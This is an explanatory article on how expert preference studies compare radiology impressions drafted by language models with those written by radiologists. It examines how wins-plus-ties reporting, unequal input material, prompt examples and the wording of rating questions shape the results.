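# Comparing radiology impressions written by language models and by radiologists: what expert preference studies measure and where they mislead

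## What an impression is and how the first comparisons were made

In a radiology report, a radiologist records what an imaging examination showed. The report ends with the impression, a few lines that give the main conclusions and any advice about further tests. Language models, programs that write text by repeatedly predicting the next word, can now draft the impression from the rest of the report. To find out whether these drafts are good enough, researchers usually run a preference study. They show physicians a model's impression and a radiologist's impression of the same examination, hide which is which, and ask which is better or how good each one is. Abstracts often summarize the answers of these physicians, called raters, as a single percentage. That percentage depends heavily on how the researchers set up the comparison, and a draft can do well even if it omits something important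 or asserts something the radiologist never saw.

### The parts of a report and who reads them

The American College of Radiology's *ACR Practice Parameter for Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings*, revised in 2025, suggests a format for reports that ends with the impression. The report first identifies the patient and the examination, then gives the relevant clinical information. The body covers the procedure, the findings (what the radiologist saw, described in anatomical and pathological terms), anything that limited the examination, an answer to the clinician's question and a comparison with earlier scans. The impression should give a specific diagnosis where possible, a differential diagnosis (a list of conditions that could explain the findings) where appropriate, and a suggestion for follow-up where one would help. A very short report can omit the impression. *Enhancing clinician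 and patient understanding of radiology reports*, a 2020 review of six guidelines from different countries, found much the same order in five of them.

An impression does more than shorten the findings. *Learning to Summarize Radiology Findings* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2018) includes a report on a swollen ankle whose findings describe mineralization, alignment, joint spaces and soft tissues and name no abnormality. The radiologist's impression was "normal left ankle radiographs." To write that, a radiologist or a model has to judge that the whole study is normal, which the findings don't state, and take the word "left" from the background section, because the findings don't include it either.

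Zhang and colleagues also repeat the claim that over half of referring physicians read only the impression, which they trace to publications from 1988 and 2011. Newer surveys found lower shares. In *How do non-radiologist physicians read and use the radiology report?* (Kassab, Bailly and colleagues, 2026), 17.4% of 1,253 French physicians said they read only the conclusion of CT and MRI reports. In *Decoding collaboration obstacles*, 39.0% of 59 clinicians who work with neuroradiologists said they mainly read the impression. Neither sample is representative of the profession. Only 7.4% of the physicians the French team approached replied, and most of those were under 35. Respondents may also overstate how much of a report they read.

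Still, about 81% of the French respondents said they always read the conclusion, or impression, compared with 37.5% for the findings, and 31.8% use the conclusion to decide whether to read the findings. 55.7% copy the conclusion word for word into the patient's record. Kassab and colleagues put that share at 88.9% among emergency physicians. A wrong phrase in an impression can therefore reach people who never open the radiology report.

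There is some direct evidence that a finding is less likely to be followed up when the impression omits it. *Follow-up of incidental pulmonary nodules and the radiology report* (2014) reviewed 1,000 emergency-department CT scans of the lung arteries, which physicians order to look for clots (pulmonary embolism). About a tenth of the scans showed, by chance, a lung nodule that needed follow-up under published guidelines. Patients got that follow-up in 28 of 96 cases, but in none of the 12 where the radiologist mentioned the nodule only in the findings. That group is small, and a true follow-up rate of one in four would produce no follow-ups in 12 cases about 3% of the time, so the exact figure deserves little weight. Mentioning the nodule in the impression did not guarantee follow-up either, since even explicit instructions to follow up led to it in only 19 of 65 cases.

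Radiologists themselves quite often leave findings out of impressions. Itani, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *Adrenal lesions in young adults*, looked at reports on 253 patients aged 18 to 40 with a lesion in an adrenal gland, one of the two hormone-producing glands above the kidneys. In 23.3% of the reports, the impression did not mention the lesion. Physicians reached a specific diagnosis for 45.4% of the lesions mentioned in the impression and 20.3% of those left out. Part of that gap must come from the lesions themselves, since radiologists were more likely to mention large ones, and large lesions tend to be investigated whatever the report says about them. The omissions matter for the comparisons that follow because a model's impression is compared with what radiologists actually wrote, which is well short of ideal.

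### How a model drafts an impression

The two common ways to get an impression from a language model are prompting and fine-tuning. Prompting means giving a general-purpose model the text of the report and written instructions. Fine-tuning means training a model further on past reports and the impressions their radiologists wrote, until its drafts resemble those impressions in content and style. *Comparison of AI-generated radiology impressions* (Phadke, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) compared a system of each kind. One was OpenAI's GPT-4.1, prompted with radiology-specific instructions and no worked examples. The other was a product from the company Rad AI, fine-tuned on two to five years of reports by each radiologist in the study. Both systems received the findings, the reason for the scan and the imaging protocol, but not the images.

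### An invented case and three ways to judge it

The following case is invented. The scan is a chest CT of the kind used to look for pulmonary embolism.

> Findings: 9 mm solid nodule in the right upper lobe. Small left pleural effusion. No pulmonary embolism. Indeterminate 1.2 cm left adrenal nodule.
>
> Impression A: 9 mm solid nodule in the right upper lobe. Small left pleural effusion.
>
> Impression B: No pulmonary embolism. 9 mm solid nodule in the right upper lobe, new since the prior CT. Small left pleural effusion. Indeterminate 1.2 cm left adrenal nodule.

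A pleural effusion is fluid around the lung, and "indeterminate" means that the adrenal nodule cannot be identified from the images. Impression A is short and omits two of the four findings. Impression B includes all four and adds a comparison with an earlier scan that the findings do not mention. Physicians could reasonably disagree about which is better, and either text could have come from a radiologist or a model.

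In a preference study, researchers ask that question many times. They draw a sample of finished reports, remove the impressions and have the model write new ones from what remains. They then hide the source of each text (blinding), question the raters and tally the answers. Phadke and colleagues did this with 200 CT reports from a cancer center, 50 drawn at random from each of four radiologists. Ten clinicians scored three impressions per report (the radiologist's and one from each of two systems) without knowing the source, and then named the one they preferred.

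Their study combined two formats that other researchers use separately. In the first, raters see the texts together and choose one, or rank them if there are more than two. Choosing is quick and works well for small differences, but the result is purely relative, so a rater who picks B over A may still think B is unsafe to sign. The tally also records only which text the rater picked, not why.

Raters can also score each text alone, either on a scale or by saying whether they would accept it, which gives each source its own score. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a systematic review from September 2026, describes a large study of this type on whole chest X-ray reports, in which raters accepted 70.5% of the model's reports and 73.3% of the radiologists'. If the researchers had scored only the model's reports, 70.5% might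 have looked like a poor result, even though raters accepted the radiologists' reports only slightly more often.

In the remaining format, editing, a radiologist changes the draft until it is fit to sign, and the researchers record what changed and how long the work took. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* followed radiologists who edited drafts of whole X-ray reports in routine care. In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, a small trial from 2026, three radiologists accepted about 59% of a model's suggestions while writing their reports. One accepted 41% and another 68%, so an acceptance rate reflects the radiologist as well as the model. Editing comes closest to real use, but it can miss errors. A radiologist who does not check "new since the prior CT" will leave the phrase in, and the record will show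 the sentence as unchanged, as if it were correct. Phadke and colleagues did not measure editing.

### The 2018 study: one radiologist, one hundred reports

Zhang and colleagues at Stanford University introduced the format in which experts choose between impressions to this field in their 2018 paper. They described their work as the first attempt, to their knowledge, to generate impressions from findings automatically. Their system was much smaller than today's language models, and they trained it only for this task. The training data was 70% of a collection of 87,127 X-ray reports from Stanford Hospital, which covered twelve body parts and were written between 2000 and 2014. One part of the network read the findings, and another wrote the impression one word at a time, either choosing a word from its vocabulary or copying one from the findings. A separate component read the background section,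 which allowed the system to correctly write "left ankle" in a case where a rival model wrote "right".

Researchers usually evaluated such systems with ROUGE, a family of scores that measure how many words and word sequences a machine summary shares with a human one. The Stanford system scored higher on ROUGE than its rivals, but Zhang and colleagues recognized that shared words are weak evidence that a summary is useful, so they also ran a test with a board-certified radiologist. They drew 100 reports at random from the test set. The radiologist saw each report with the human and system impressions in random order, and marked one as better or the two as roughly equal. The radiologist preferred the human impression in 33 cases and the system's in 16, and rated the two roughly equal in 51. The paper's abstract combines the 16 and the 51 to report that 67% of the system impressions were "at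 least as good" as the human ones. By the same calculation, 84% of the human impressions were at least as good as the system's.

The researchers supported their reading of the result as a sign of "significant clinical validity" by pointing out that a random string of words would almost never tie with a human impression. That is true, but random text is a very weak baseline, and a stock phrase would be a better one. Many X-rays are normal, and on a normal X-ray "no acute abnormality" will tie with nearly any other impression. The trade site AuntMinnie, reporting on a conference talk in which Zhang presented the same counts, noted that the system did better on brief or negative studies and struggled when the findings were long. The 51 ties may therefore include many cases where there was little to get wrong. The paper does not break them down, and with a single rater we can't tell how a second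 radiologist would have voted.

The researchers also checked 100 other outputs for errors themselves, using the human impression as the standard. They judged 63 good. In 24 the system had missed critical information, and in 8 it had written something inaccurate or absent from the findings. In one case the radiologist's impression began with a slight slippage of a vertebra in the lower spine, but the system left this out and wrote "no acute bony or articular abnormality" instead. The system also tended to miss recommendations for follow-up, because radiologists often add these from their own knowledge, without any indication in the findings. These outputs came from a different sample than the 100 that the radiologist judged, so we don't know how many of the 67 favourable verdicts went to impressions with a critical omission. Probably at least some did, since about a quarter of the outputs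 the researchers checked had one.

### The 2019 study: training for factual correctness

A year later, an overlapping group, Zhang, Merck and colleagues (2019), tried to reduce these errors in *Optimizing the Factual Correctness of a Summary*. They stated that about 30% of the earlier model's outputs contained factual errors. The 2018 error check comes near that number only if omissions count as factual errors, since inaccurate or invented statements made up just 8%. The 2019 paper treats omissions and incorrect statements together, both in its training method and in its questions to raters.

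They concluded that models learned to imitate wording and could get the facts backwards with little penalty. In one example, the radiologist reports a pneumothorax, which is air around a collapsed lung. A summary stating that there is no pneumothorax scores 0.77 on a ROUGE measure because nearly all its words match the radiologist's, while a correct summary in different words scores 0.44.

The remedy was a second score for facts. A program called the CheXpert labeler reads an impression and marks, for each item on a list of common chest observations such as edema or pleural effusion, whether the text reports it as present. The researchers ran it on the model's draft and on the radiologist's impression. The factual score $s$ of a draft is the share of the $m$ items on which the two agree:

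$$s = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}[v_i = \hat{v}_i]$$

Here $v_i$ is the label for item $i$ in the radiologist's impression, $\hat{v}_i$ is the label in the draft, and the bracket is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Leaving out an effusion that the radiologist reported lowers $s$ as much as making one up. Training then used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to a numerical reward. The model sampled a draft, and the program computed a reward from $s$ and the ROUGE score, weighted equally. If the reward was higher than the one for the model's default draft, training made the sampled wording more likely, and if it was lower, less likely. A small additional term kept the language close to what radiologists write.

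On Stanford chest X-rays, factual agreement rose from 55.9 to 64.5, measured as an average of F1 scores, which penalize both missed and false observations. Rewarding word overlap alone raised it to 63.2, so the fact-checking part of the reward added little.

The human evaluation was more elaborate than the one in 2018. Two board-certified radiologists each reviewed 50 reports. For each report, they saw the full findings and three impressions in shuffled order, one written by a human, one by the older model design and one by the new model. They ranked the impressions, with ties allowed, on fluency, on factual correctness and completeness taken together, and on overall quality. The researchers then converted the rankings into pairwise results, including comparisons between the new model's impressions and the human ones.

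| Question | Model better | Tie | Human better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 17% | 54% | 29% |
| Factual correctness and completeness | 23% | 49% | 28% |
| Overall quality | 44% | 17% | 39% |

The 72% that Zhang and colleagues report for factual correctness again combines wins (23%) and ties (49%). Overall, the radiologists slightly preferred the model's impressions, by 44% to 39%. Two radiologists each ranked 50 reports, so the lead is five judgments out of 100, too few to rule out chance. The lead is also odd, because the human impressions did better on both of the specific questions. The radiologists may have valued something that neither question covered, or the lead may be noise. The paper doesn't report how closely the two radiologists agreed, which would have helped to decide between these explanations.

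The factual score has limits that affect what the model could learn from it. It compares a draft only with the radiologist's impression, because the labeler worked less well on the findings. A model therefore loses credit when it correctly mentions an effusion that the radiologist left out. The score covered a short list of observations, nine for the Stanford reports, and for simplicity the researchers treated "pneumonia is likely" the same as "pneumonia is present". They acknowledged that the score misses errors such as a wrong adjective. In the invented case, only the pleural effusion is on the list. Impressions A and B both report it, so they would earn the same factual score, regardless of the adrenal nodule and the phrase about the prior CT.

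Another 2019 result casts doubt on the 2018 figure. The older design in the three-way ranking was the 2018 system, retrained on chest X-rays. The two radiologists found its impressions much less correct than the human ones and lower in quality. A year earlier, a single radiologist had judged 67% of the same design's impressions "at least as good" as the human ones. The 2018 sample, however, mixed chest reports with reports on ankles, shoulders and other bones, where a normal result is easy to summarize. The 67% therefore partly reflected the mix of cases and the person judging them.

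Adding wins and ties together is still a standard way to report these comparisons. The 2026 systematic review cites a study of whole chest X-ray reports in which the model's version was "equivalent to or preferred over" the clinician's in 77.7% of cases from one dataset and 56.1% from another. Both the model's and the clinicians' reports contained clinically significant errors. Phadke and colleagues overstate the earliest of these wins-plus-ties figures, writing that radiologists rated the 2018 system's impressions as equivalent to human ones in 67% of cases. Only one radiologist judged the 100 pairs, calling 51 equal and preferring the human impression twice as often as the system's in the other 49.

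## What each side had to work from

A radiologist writes an impression with the images on screen, usually with earlier scans to compare and often with access to the patient's chart. The model normally receives only text, most of it the radiologist's own findings. Raters then judge the two impressions as though both came from the same material. This mismatch can favour either side, depending largely on what the researchers treat as the right answer.

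### What the model receives

The amount of text the models received varies between studies. In *Exploring the Boundaries of GPT-4 in Radiology*, Liu, Hyland and colleagues (2023) at Microsoft gave OpenAI's GPT-4 only the findings. The two systems that Phadke and colleagues tested received the findings and the reason for the scan. In *An open-source fine-tuned large language model for radiological impression generation*, Serapio, Chaudhari and colleagues (2024) gave their model the whole report except the impression.

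The reason for a scan can change what a finding means. A hazy patch in the lung suggests pneumonia in a patient with a fever, but may suggest something else in one who has just had radiotherapy. Clinicians who order scans often give little detail about the reason. AuntMinnie's *Can LLMs fill the communication gap with referring clinicians?* describes a study at the University of California, San Francisco, in which 6.64% of clinicians' reasons earned the top rating for comprehensiveness. When Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the reason from the patient's notes, the share was 37.14%. A radiologist who gets a request with little detail can open the patient's chart, but the models in these comparisons could not.

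Extra material seems to help. *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation from brain MRI* (2026) tested ten models on 4,293 reports from three medical centers. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, did particularly well when the researchers gave it structured findings and clinical information. Asking for three possible diagnoses instead of one raised accuracy per patient from 87.1% to 97.6%, at least partly because three guesses are more likely to include the right answer.

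The model also receives a finished set of findings. The radiologist has already done the skilled work of spotting a 9 mm nodule on a chest CT, for example, measuring it and deciding that it is solid. A model that ties with a radiologist in these studies has therefore matched the radiologist only at summarizing those findings.

The radiologist may have corrected the findings while writing the impression. Rad AI, the company behind the fine-tuned system in Phadke and colleagues' study, states in *A Small Section on the Radiology Report With Outsized Impact* that radiologists make meaningful changes to the findings in about 5% of reports while reviewing its drafts. This is a vendor's figure about its own product, but anyone summarizing a report may notice a mistake in it. When researchers use finished reports from an archive, the model receives findings that already include any such corrections.

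### The radiologist's impression is a routine one

The human text in these comparisons is usually the impression a radiologist filed during routine work. Phadke and colleagues took theirs from ordinary CT reports from 2023 and 2024, when the hospital used no AI tool for impressions. Liu and colleagues took theirs from two public collections of chest X-ray reports, MIMIC and Open-i. These radiologists were writing for a clinician rather than for a comparison, probably with other scans waiting, and could leave out what they expected the clinician to know.

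A routine impression is a sensible standard for judging whether a model's draft would be as good as what clinicians get now, but a weak one for judging whether the model writes as well as a radiologist can. In Itani and colleagues' sample, radiologists left adrenal lesions out of almost a quarter of impressions, which gives some idea of how far routine impressions fall short of what radiologists can write.

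Hospitals also differ in how they routinely produce reports. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* (2026) describes a workflow in which junior physicians draft the report and senior physicians check and sign it. Comparing an impression from such a hospital with a model's draft means comparing two physicians' work with text that no one has reviewed. Some researchers have instead compared models with trainees, which changes the human standard again.

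The radiologist also has the advantage of having written the findings. After describing six abnormalities, the radiologist knows which one was worrying, even if the description doesn't show it, and can add something to the impression that the findings omit. A second radiologist given only the findings would lack that knowledge, as the model does. Comparing the model with that second radiologist would isolate skill at summarizing, but neither Liu and colleagues nor Phadke and colleagues made this comparison.

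### Earlier scans

The Microsoft study is now mainly of historical interest, since it used the first release of GPT-4, but its published examples show clearly what unequal material does to a comparison. One radiologist compared GPT-4's impressions with the existing human ones for 120 reports. Liu and colleagues give the results as percentages, which correspond to these counts:

| Collection | Human preferred | Equivalent | GPT-4 preferred | Ambiguous |
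|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-i (80 reports) | 23 | 35 | 21 | 1 |
| MIMIC (40 reports) | 10 | 4 | 23 | 3 |

The researchers summarized this as GPT-4 being preferred or comparable in about 70% of cases, again counting ties as wins. GPT-4 and the radiologists were about even on Open-i, while on MIMIC GPT-4 won more than twice as often as it lost. The rater and the prompting method were the same, so the difference is probably partly due to the human impressions in each collection. The researchers warned that one radiologist's style and preferences would influence the result, and they don't mention blinding.

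In one Open-i case, the findings mention an enlarged heart and some hazy areas in the lungs, but no earlier scan. GPT-4's impression began with "stable cardiomegaly", meaning an enlarged heart that hasn't changed, though GPT-4 had no earlier scan to compare against. The phrase may have come from the similar reports that the researchers put into the prompt as examples. The radiologist still preferred this impression to the human one, and Liu and colleagues present it as more faithful to the findings.

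More often, the radiologist makes a comparison that the model cannot. One human impression from MIMIC ends with "Pulmonary vascular congestion appears improved." The findings don't mention congestion, so the radiologist had presumably looked at a previous X-ray. For a clinician treating heart failure, this could be the most useful sentence in the report, but GPT-4 could only have made it up. A model can repeat a comparison that is already in the findings, such as that an effusion has resolved since the last scan, but it can't make a new one.

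Raters who value such a sentence will mark the model down for omitting information it never received, while those who check each impression against the findings may mark the radiologist down because the findings don't support the sentence. In the congestion case, the radiologist preferred GPT-4's version. The comparison with the earlier scan was not the only difference, because GPT-4 had also included a sign of past asbestos exposure that the human impression left out. In 2024, a Stanford team told its raters to disregard mentions of earlier scans. This makes the test fairer but excludes one of the things clinicians want from an impression.

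### Findings that are wrong

Another MIMIC report contradicts itself. The radiologist described the heart as "moderately enlarged" in the findings but called the enlargement mild in the impression. GPT-4 wrote "moderate", and Liu and colleagues count this as correct and the radiologist's impression as an error. GPT-4's version is faithful to the findings, but the radiologist may have misjudged the heart there and corrected the judgment in the impression. Only the X-ray could show which description is accurate.

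The same problem arises in a milder form when radiologists interpret the findings. In another Open-i example, the findings mention "left basilar opacities", pale areas at the base of the left lung. The radiologist's impression calls them atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, while GPT-4 repeated "opacities". The rater preferred GPT-4's text, and the researchers again describe it as more faithful. But an impression is supposed to name the probable cause, and the radiologist could see the image. If raters treat the findings as the standard, they may prefer a model's repetition of them to a radiologist's interpretation.

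Errors in findings are a practical concern, although it is hard to say how common they are. For *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models* (2026), researchers at a hospital in Wenzhou collected 4,480 reports with records of later changes. They kept 1,363 after excluding reports whose errors could be verified only by looking at the images again, reports with a revised diagnosis after a misdiagnosis, and controversial reports. Because all the collected reports had been changed, these numbers cannot be used to estimate the general error rate, but they suggest that many corrections involve problems that a reader could not resolve from the text alone.

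When an error of that kind stays in the findings, a model that summarizes them faithfully will repeat it in the impression, and the radiologist who made it usually will too. Raters without images will probably mark both impressions correct. If the radiologist corrects the error only in the impression, the same raters may penalize that impression even though it is the accurate one.

### Length, examples and the 2025 study of nine models

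The largest set of published scores for different models and prompts comes from *Large Language Models in Summarizing Radiology Report Impressions for Lung Cancer* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The study used 100 CT reports, 100 ultrasound reports and 100 reports on PET-CT, which combines CT with a scan of metabolic activity. All were in Chinese and came from patients with suspected or confirmed lung cancer at a Beijing cancer hospital. Nine models wrote impressions from the findings. Five were commercial: Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen, Baidu's ERNIE Bot, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude. The other four were open-source, and the researchers excluded them from the human evaluation after they did worse on automatic scores and produced more broken outputs.

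Two thoracic surgeons and a radiologist scored the rest from 1 to 5 on five criteria. Completeness and correctness measured how well the model's text covered and agreed with the radiologist's impression. The raters also judged how well the text avoided redundant content (conciseness), how closely it resembled the radiologist's writing ("verisimilitude"), and whether it could replace the radiologist's impression ("replaceability"). They saw the findings and both impressions, but no images. They knew which impression was the radiologist's, but not which model or prompt had produced the other.

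This design makes the human impression correct by definition. If that impression includes a change since an earlier scan, a model loses points for completeness by omitting it, even if the change isn't in the findings. The raters didn't score human impressions, so the replaceability scores have no human baseline. An impression by a different radiologist at the same hospital might well have scored below 5.

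Every prompt included instructions to act as a radiologist and to be clear and concise. Some also included one or three example reports from the hospital with their impressions. The next table shows the CT scores, averaged here across the five commercial models.

| Criterion | No examples | One example | Three examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.70 | 4.65 | 4.67 |
| Correctness | 3.96 | 4.13 | 4.15 |
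| Conciseness | 2.15 | 3.48 | 3.68 |
| Verisimilitude | 2.63 | 3.51 | 3.68 |
| Replaceability | 2.58 | 3.19 | 3.28 |

Asking for concise text evidently did little, since models given only that instruction scored close to 2 ("relatively redundant") on conciseness. Adding one example to the prompt raised conciseness by more than a point and replaceability by 0.6, but hardly changed completeness. Much of what the raters disliked was therefore length and style, which a small change to the prompt could largely fix.

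The examples probably taught the models how long an impression at this hospital should be. The hospital's ultrasound impressions are very short, and Tongyi Qianwen's conciseness on ultrasound rose from 1.38 to 3.35 with one example. On PET-CT, where the human impressions are much longer, Claude's conciseness fell from 2.68 to 2.06 with one example, and its completeness rose slightly. Tongyi Qianwen's replaceability on PET-CT fell as the researchers added examples, while ChatGPT's rose.

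Even the best combinations of model and prompt got middling average scores for replaceability: 3.54 on CT, 3.71 on ultrasound and 2.99 on PET-CT. Individual raters differed widely. On ultrasound, for example, the highest score for any combination was 2.97 from one rater, 3.82 from another and 4.56 from the third. Hu and colleagues concluded that the models could not yet replace radiologists, but the third rater's ultrasound scores come close to supporting the opposite conclusion.

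The models' raw outputs often contained explanations, disclaimers or advice, which the researchers removed by hand before anyone scored the text. They acknowledge that this probably raised the scores. Bard and Claude added the most unrelated material, so their scores least reflect what a radiologist would have seen on screen.

Length also affected the result for GPT-4.1 in Phadke and colleagues' study. Their prompt contained more than a dozen recommendations for writing impressions. GPT-4.1's impressions averaged 75 words, compared with 41 for the radiologists' and 34 for those from Rad AI's fine-tuned system. GPT-4.1 used about six items per impression, and the other two used three. On a three-point scale for conciseness, the radiologists who had written the original reports gave their own impressions 2.75 and gave 1.30 to those by GPT-4.1. They rated GPT-4.1's text slightly more complete.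 Phadke and colleagues accept that a better prompt might have changed the comparison. The Beijing results suggest that a few sample impressions could have closed much of the gap in conciseness, but Phadke and colleagues did not try this.

### How adaptation moves the result

Liu and colleagues improved GPT-4's impressions by changing the prompt, without any further training. They used a ROUGE score out of 100 to measure how closely the impressions matched the human ones in the MIMIC collection. GPT-4 scored 22.5 with instructions alone, 28.5 with ten random examples, 30.9 with a hundred random examples, and 38.4 with a hundred chosen for their similarity to the report at hand. The most elaborate method, ImpressionGPT, selects the 15 most similar reports and then refines the prompt over 17 rounds with good and bad examples. It scored 46.0, close to the 47.1 of an earlier system that other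 researchers had trained specifically for the task. The radiologist in the preference test saw only the ImpressionGPT outputs, so the 70% figure applies to GPT-4 with this extensive prompting, and a hospital that simply pasted its findings into GPT-4 could not expect the same result.

Human judgments also favour adapted models. *Comparison of a Specialized Large Language Model with GPT-4o* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues) tested a model fine-tuned to summarize CT and MRI reports. According to Carey's *Should hospitals pursue local domain LLM adaptation for radiology reports?*, human ratings of 1,800 reports found 88.9% of its summaries "completely consistent", against 43.1% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Adapted models need not be large. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) describes small models, fine-tuned on a hospital's own data, that can run on an ordinary processor and outperformed GPT-4o on a set of tasks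 that included writing impressions.

Training on other medical text is no substitute for training on radiology reports. HuatuoGPT, one of the open-source models in the Beijing study, was trained on medical consultations. When it was given PET-CT reports without examples, 38% of its outputs repeated themselves or broke off before the end, and with one example, 54% did. Baichuan, a larger general-purpose model, had neither problem on the same reports.

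An adapted model's score also depends on whether the radiologist's impression is judged against the model's or used as the reference standard. The 2024 study of WiNGPT, a model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), used it as the standard. According to AuntMinnie's *Radiology-specific LLM generates professional report impressions*, the researchers fine-tuned the model on data that included 800 radiology reports, then compared its impressions with radiologists' final ones for 3,988 patients. Median recall, the share of the radiologist's content that the model reproduced, was 0.775. Median precision, the share of the model's content that also appeared in the radiologist's text, was 0.84. A model scored this way can at best equal the radiologist, and it loses points for correcting the radiologist's mistakes. The radiologists also had more clinical context than WiNGPT. *Enhancing Radiology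 Reporting with Large Language Models* reports that the model was weaker on specific diagnoses, which the researchers attributed to its lack of this wider context.

The largest project of this kind, *Fine-Tuned Large Language Models for Automated Radiology Impression Generation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), used human impressions both to train a model, MIRA, and to test it. The project built MIRA from 1.87 million CT, MRI and X-ray reports, written between 2019 and 2024 at 42 hospitals in 22 Chinese provinces. The test sets held 78,544 reports from within the project and 27,471 from outside it. MIRA's drafts were closer to the radiologists' impressions when the prompts took account of the hospital and the type of scan, and they matched those impressions better than GPT-4o's did. Some of that advantage must come from MIRA's training on the way Chinese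 hospitals write, which GPT-4o had no comparable chance to learn.

Li and colleagues also had 24 radiologists from six centers compare MIRA's impressions with the human ones, without knowing which was which. OC Academy's *MIRA*, a short summary of the study, reports that MIRA "matched or exceeded" the human impression in 69% of cases and saved 0.46 minutes of drafting time per report. Like the 67% from 2018, the 69% combines wins and ties, so we can't tell from it whether MIRA won more often than it lost.

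### How old the tested models are

Most of these models were out of date by the time the results appeared. Hu and colleagues collected almost all their outputs in January 2024 and reported on eight models that June in a preprint, *The current status of large language models in summarizing radiology report impressions*. They added Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October and published the full study in April 2025. The version of ChatGPT they tested ran on GPT-3.5, which was already a generation behind GPT-4. Claude was newer than the other models by most of a year, but it led only on ultrasound, and the two Chinese commercial models did better on CT and PET-CT.

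The studies from 2026 did not use much more current models. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, as their general-purpose comparison. Sheng, Tang and Wu (2026) also used GPT-4o, after fine-tuning it, in *Fine-Tuned Multimodal GPT-4o for Generating Diagnostic Impressions in Breast MRI*, a conference abstract from May. Phadke and colleagues' GPT-4.1, from April 2025, appears to be the newest OpenAI model tested against radiologists' impressions. As of early December 2026, no published comparison seems to use a model from late 2026.

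The published scores for general-purpose models therefore describe systems that are about one and a half to four years old. Some of the faults are probably specific to those systems, and newer models may well keep to a requested length or avoid broken outputs more reliably. Phadke and colleagues argue that better reasoning alone won't give a model a hospital's conventions, because models learn these from local reports. The Beijing results suggest that a few examples in the prompt can supply many of them. But if the radiologist didn't record whether a nodule has grown, even a much better model can't determine that from the findings.

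## How the questions define a good impression

A physician may prefer one impression to another because it covers more of the findings, or simply because it is shorter. To separate these reasons, researchers ask raters about particular qualities, and the wording of the questions determines which faults can lower a score. Some later researchers have followed the questions used in *Adapted Large Language Models Can Outperform Medical Experts in Clinical Text Summarization*, a Stanford University study of GPT-4 by Van Veen, Van Uden and colleagues (2023).

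### Completeness, correctness and conciseness

The Stanford raters saw a source text and two summaries of it. The question on completeness was "Which summary more completely captures important information?" Van Veen and colleagues treat it as a comparison of recall, a term from information retrieval for the share of the relevant items that a search finds. For an impression, this becomes:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{important findings that the impression includes}}{\text{important findings in the source text}}$$

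The question on correctness was "Which summary includes less false information?" The researchers link it to precision, the share of a search's results that are relevant. For an impression:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{statements in the impression that the source text supports}}{\text{all statements in the impression}}$$

The findings in the invented chest CT case contain four items. Impression A includes two of them, so its recall is 0.5 if all four are important. Its precision is 1, because the findings support everything in it. Impression B has a recall of 1. It makes five statements, counting "new since the prior CT" separately, and the findings support four of them, so its precision is 0.8. B should score higher on completeness and A on correctness, but the two questions don't establish which advantage matters more.

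Raters don't calculate these fractions. Unlike precision, the question about correctness favours short texts, because "less false information" refers to an amount rather than a share. A two-word impression has little room for error, and a blank one could never be rated worse on correctness because it contains no false information.

The third question, on conciseness, was "Which summary contains less non-important information?" A long impression can therefore count as concise if everything in it is important. Each rater decides what is important, and that decision also affects how they judge completeness. A rater who thinks the small effusion is unimportant will mark down an impression that includes it as less concise, while a rater who thinks it is important will mark down an impression that omits it as incomplete.

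Van Veen and colleagues acknowledge that a gastroenterologist, a radiologist and an oncologist might want different summaries for a patient whose cancer has spread to the liver. *Automatic Personalized Impression Generation for PET Reports Using Large Language Models* (2023), which scored impressions on six dimensions of quality, similarly notes that one case can have several acceptable impressions. Researchers often don't define what makes an impression good. Bednarczyk, Reichenpfader and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models*, reviewed 30 studies and criticized one for stating that it aimed to produce "a few significant impressions" without explaining what made an impression significant.

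Studies also define the same qualities differently. Hu and colleagues' raters in Beijing judged completeness and correctness against the radiologist's impression, whereas the Stanford raters judged them against the source text. If a radiologist had filed Impression A, a model that added the adrenal nodule would score higher on completeness under the Stanford definition but not under the Beijing one.

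Some studies have no separate question about correctness. For *Radiology-GPT* (2023), two radiologists rated impressions on understandability, coherence, relevance, conciseness and clinical utility. The closest they came to rating correctness was judging whether the impression followed logically from the findings. In *Exploring the Role of AI in Enhancing Nuclear Medicine Report Impressions* (July 2026), raters answered a single yes-or-no question about whether the information was correct and relevant given the findings. ChatGPT-4o's impressions passed 92% of the time and trainees' impressions 91%. Because the question combined correctness with relevance, the results don't show whether the impressions that failed contained false statements or only irrelevant ones.

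### Faithful to the findings or true of the patient

An impression is faithful if it agrees with the findings it summarizes. Whether it is true depends on the patient's body. The two usually go together, but a statement can have either quality without the other. In the invented case, suppose that the radiologist said "left" by mistake when dictating the findings and the effusion is really on the right. Suppose also that the lung nodule is indeed new. Statements in an impression could then fall into any of these four groups:

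| | True of the patient | False of the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful to the findings | "9 mm solid nodule in the right upper lobe" | "Small left pleural effusion" |
| Not faithful to the findings | "New since the prior CT" | "No adrenal nodule" |

Raters who have only the text can tell which row a statement belongs to, but usually not which column. Without the images, a radiologist can answer the Stanford question about "false information" only by comparing the impression with the findings and perhaps noticing something medically implausible.

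An unsupported statement is also more likely to be true when it comes from a radiologist, who could look at the images and earlier scans. Blinding, which is otherwise desirable, prevents raters from taking this into account.

To keep the comparison fair, Van Veen and colleagues told raters to disregard references to earlier scans and recommendations for further studies. But raters could not tell the sources apart, so if they followed the instruction consistently, they would also have disregarded any reference to an earlier scan that GPT-4 made up, like the "stable cardiomegaly" in Liu and colleagues' study.

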